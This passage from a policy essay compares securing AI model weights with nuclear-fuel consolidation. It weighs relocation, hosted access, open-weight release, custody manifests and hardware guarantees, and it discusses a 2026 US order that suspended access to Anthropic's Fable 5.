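In 2024 Belfield wrote that no AI company had reached the third of five security levels defined by the research organisation RAND. A company at that level could probably stop criminal hacking groups and insiders. Scher and Thiergart warned that protection against the most capable governments could take many years. Hendrycks and colleagues think aiming for such protection is implausible, because a developer would have to remove many foreign researchers and move the rest to an isolated place. Unlike uranium in a vault, a model still under development needs the engineers who are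 building it.

Hendrycks and colleagues recommend a lower level of security, enough to stop well-funded terrorists and any employee who wants to release the weights. Many sites could meet that standard, so a developer might do better to improve security at its own site than to move the weights.

Scher and Thiergart advise against putting the best-guarded data centres on military bases, because governments would be reluctant to let foreign inspectors in. A site that is well protected against theft could therefore make an international agreement harder to check.

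The developer also has to trust the host. When the United States took Kazakhstan's uranium in Project Sapphire, it gained almost nothing it didn't already have. But a government that hosted a foreign company's weights could study or copy one of that company's most valuable secrets. The United States later put the uranium under IAEA safeguards to show that the material had not gone into weapons. Inspectors have no equally simple way to show that a host has not copied the weights.

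Scher and Thiergart discuss a data centre, perhaps in a neutral country, that rival governments could all trust for checking how countries had used their chips. Each government would need confidence that none of the companies that designed and made the hardware had left a secret way in. Scher and Thiergart thought this might take years of joint work. A shared store for weights would face the same problem.

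In Belfield's partnership, the American government would probably make the decisions and consult its allies. Unhappy allies could withdraw, but one that had deleted its own copies of the weights would have little left to withdraw. He points out that Britain and Canada gave research and scientists to the Manhattan Project, and the United States denied them access to the atomic bomb after the war. A smaller country could also object that the host was keeping its own weights, as South Africa did over uranium.

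### Weights that are already public

Some developers publish their weights for anyone to download, which leaves no holder to negotiate with and no site to clear. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, writes that developers lose control of weights once they publish them, though he thinks governments can still use export controls at certain points. The nuclear programmes never faced anything comparable, because even if a supplier sent fuel to 40 countries, nobody could make a new fuel element by copying an old one.

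Scher and colleagues accept this limit in their draft treaty. By their count, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models above its main cap on computing by mid-2025, and had openly released many of them. They concluded that governments could not stop people from using the released models. Their draft would instead ban large amounts of further training on them, which requires a concentration of chips that inspectors might find.

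Governments have more influence before a model's weights are released. Hendrycks and colleagues propose an international agreement not to publish the weights of models as capable as an expert virologist. The agreement would need China's participation, and China has embraced open-weight models, according to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*. Moving one country's closed models to secure sites would lose most of its benefit if another country published models of similar ability.

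### Hosted access compared with conversion

Reactor conversion worked because operators wanted neutrons and did not much care which fuel produced them. Similarly, most users of an AI model want its answers. Hosted access provides answers from the same model without giving every customer a copy of the weights to guard.

The host can also notice misuse. Anthropic required customer data for Fable 5 to be retained for 30 days so that it could investigate attempts to get around the safeguards. This reduces customers' privacy, and a government or hospital may not want a foreign company to keep its questions.

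Hosted access reduces the number of vulnerable sites but, unlike reactor conversion, doesn't replace the dangerous material with something safer. After Ghana's reactor changed fuel, its HEU left the country and the reactor no longer needed any. When a customer uses a hosted model, the weights still exist at the host, where a thief can steal them.

It also makes the user far more dependent on the supplier. Ghana received a core that will last many years, but access to an AI model can be cut off suddenly. On 12 June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to Fable 5 and a related model, Mythos 5, for every foreign national. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the company therefore had to switch both models off for all its customers. Khawam explains that Anthropic could not check each user's nationality in real time,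 so Americans lost access too.

Anthropic understood that the government had learned of a way to get around Fable 5's safeguards. The company complied with the order but disputed that the problem was serious enough to justify it. Fortune (2026) reported on 1 July that Fable 5 was available worldwide again, after about two weeks of work by the company and the government.

The interruption was short, but the order would worry any foreign developer considering moving its weights to the United States, because it covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. A French or Indian company that had deleted its copies at home could find its engineers barred from using the model they had built.

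Allied governments drew a similar conclusion about hosted models. Kerry (2026), in *The Trump administration’s embargo on Anthropic’s latest models scorches its hopes*, reports that the European Union's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, called the cut-off "another wake-up call" for Europe. He counts some 46 countries publicly funding about 135 projects to build AI under their own control. Many had started before June, so the order did not cause them, but it strengthened their supporters' case.

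A host that cuts off its customers to reduce one danger may prompt more national projects, which would mean more sites with valuable weights. Nuclear fuel suppliers had a related problem, because reactor operators were more willing to give up highly enriched uranium if they trusted the supplier to keep delivering low-enriched uranium.

A host could reduce the dependence by promising to give notice before ending access, or by running the model in several countries. A contract would not have protected customers from the June order, because Anthropic had to obey its government. Having a foreign operator run copies abroad might have helped, but each copy would need its own protection.

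### What carries over from the nuclear record

The advice to use fewer sites applies even more strongly to weights than to uranium. If uranium is split among ten stores, a thief who enters one gets only what is in that building, but a thief can copy the whole model from any one of ten data centres that hold its weights.

Consolidating uranium also has a drawback that only partly applies to model weights. Moving uranium from ten stores into one building lets a thief take more at once, but ten copies of the same model are worth no more to a thief than one. If several developers kept different models at the same site, however, a thief could gain more by breaking in. A site with every leading model would attract the most capable thieves, and one dishonest administrator might have access to all the models.

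Interim protection is more valuable for weights than it was for highly enriched uranium, because a developer may need to protect a model only until equally capable ones are widely available. If that takes two years, good security during that time may provide most of the benefit of moving the weights.

A donor should also provide the replacement before asking the owner to give up the original, as with Ghana's new reactor core. A developer would want to see its model running properly at the new site, with its staff and customers connected, before deleting anything. It would also want a promise that the host government could not easily break, which is harder to provide than a reactor core.

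Payment can work for small holders. Universities and start-ups with a few dozen chips might gladly accept subsidised space in a secure data centre, and moving their weights there would be part of the service. Governments could afford this, but they would have to keep paying, since a university that lost its subsidy could move its chips and weights back.

The most promising lesson is to supply material on terms that don't depend on the customer returning it. Pakistan had the American fuel and refused to return it, whatever the original agreement said. A supplier of weights may be able to avoid this problem by giving a customer only an encrypted copy and requiring regular permission to use it. If the supplier stops giving permission, the copy becomes useless and nobody has to collect it.

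The Agentic AI Foundation's *Verifying Model Custody on Customer Infrastructure* describes a format for such terms, called a Weight Custody Manifest. A company could run a model and keep its private records on its own computers, while the developer allowed only approved software to use the weights. A computer would receive access only after showing that it met the conditions, and the authorisation could expire.

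The technology is at an early stage, and Pogorelec (2026), in *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware*, reports that the public demonstration used synthetic evidence instead of real chips. The arrangement also gives the supplier a power over its customers that many governments disliked in June. A customer that accepts expiring permission keeps its data at home but depends on the supplier almost as much as one that uses hosted access.

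### The case for securing weights where they are

Uranium had to be removed from a site only once, whereas guarding it there was a recurring expense. This is largely reversed for a developer that keeps training new models, because it would have to relocate each important model, while a secure data centre protects both the current model and the next one. The developer still has to pay guards and engineers every year, but it does not have to renegotiate with a foreign government every few months.

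Local security also avoids the hardest problems with relocation. The developer can begin at once and keep its product, its staff can keep working, and nobody has to prove that the weights were deleted or trust a foreign host. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend familiar measures, such as giving access only to employees who need it, requiring more than a password to log in, and watching for insiders who may want to leak the weights. They also recommend letting companies vet employees more thoroughly and having governments share what they know about hackers.

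Legislators have begun to require protection in place. In July 2026 the governor of Illinois signed a law that requires large AI developers to protect their weights against theft and tampering from January 2027, according to Nee's *Addressing emerging AI security requirements in new laws through AI model weights*. The developers pay for this protection.

Better hardware could strengthen this approach. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) describes adding secure devices to AI chips to create a "logical wall" around a group of trusted machines. The weights would be usable only inside the wall. The machines could be in several countries, so location would matter less than membership in the group. In late 2025, Scher and colleagues expected it to take two to five years to develop hardware controls strong enough to resist capable governments.

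New equipment did not make up for poor procedures at the reactors that American auditors visited. An AI developer can likewise buy excellent equipment and still give too many employees access to the weights, or never test its response to an alarm. Outside inspectors would need to watch people carry out the procedures, and return after the next model arrived.

Local security also can't protect weights from the government that controls the site, because that government can order the company to hand them over. Moving the weights abroad would help only if the company did so before the order came, and the host government could then make the same demand.

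Relocation therefore probably best suits small developers that have a model worth stealing but can't afford good security. Many could move the weights to a well-guarded commercial data centre in their own country and keep control of the encryption keys. They would still have to find and delete the old copies, but would not have to give a foreign government control of their work.
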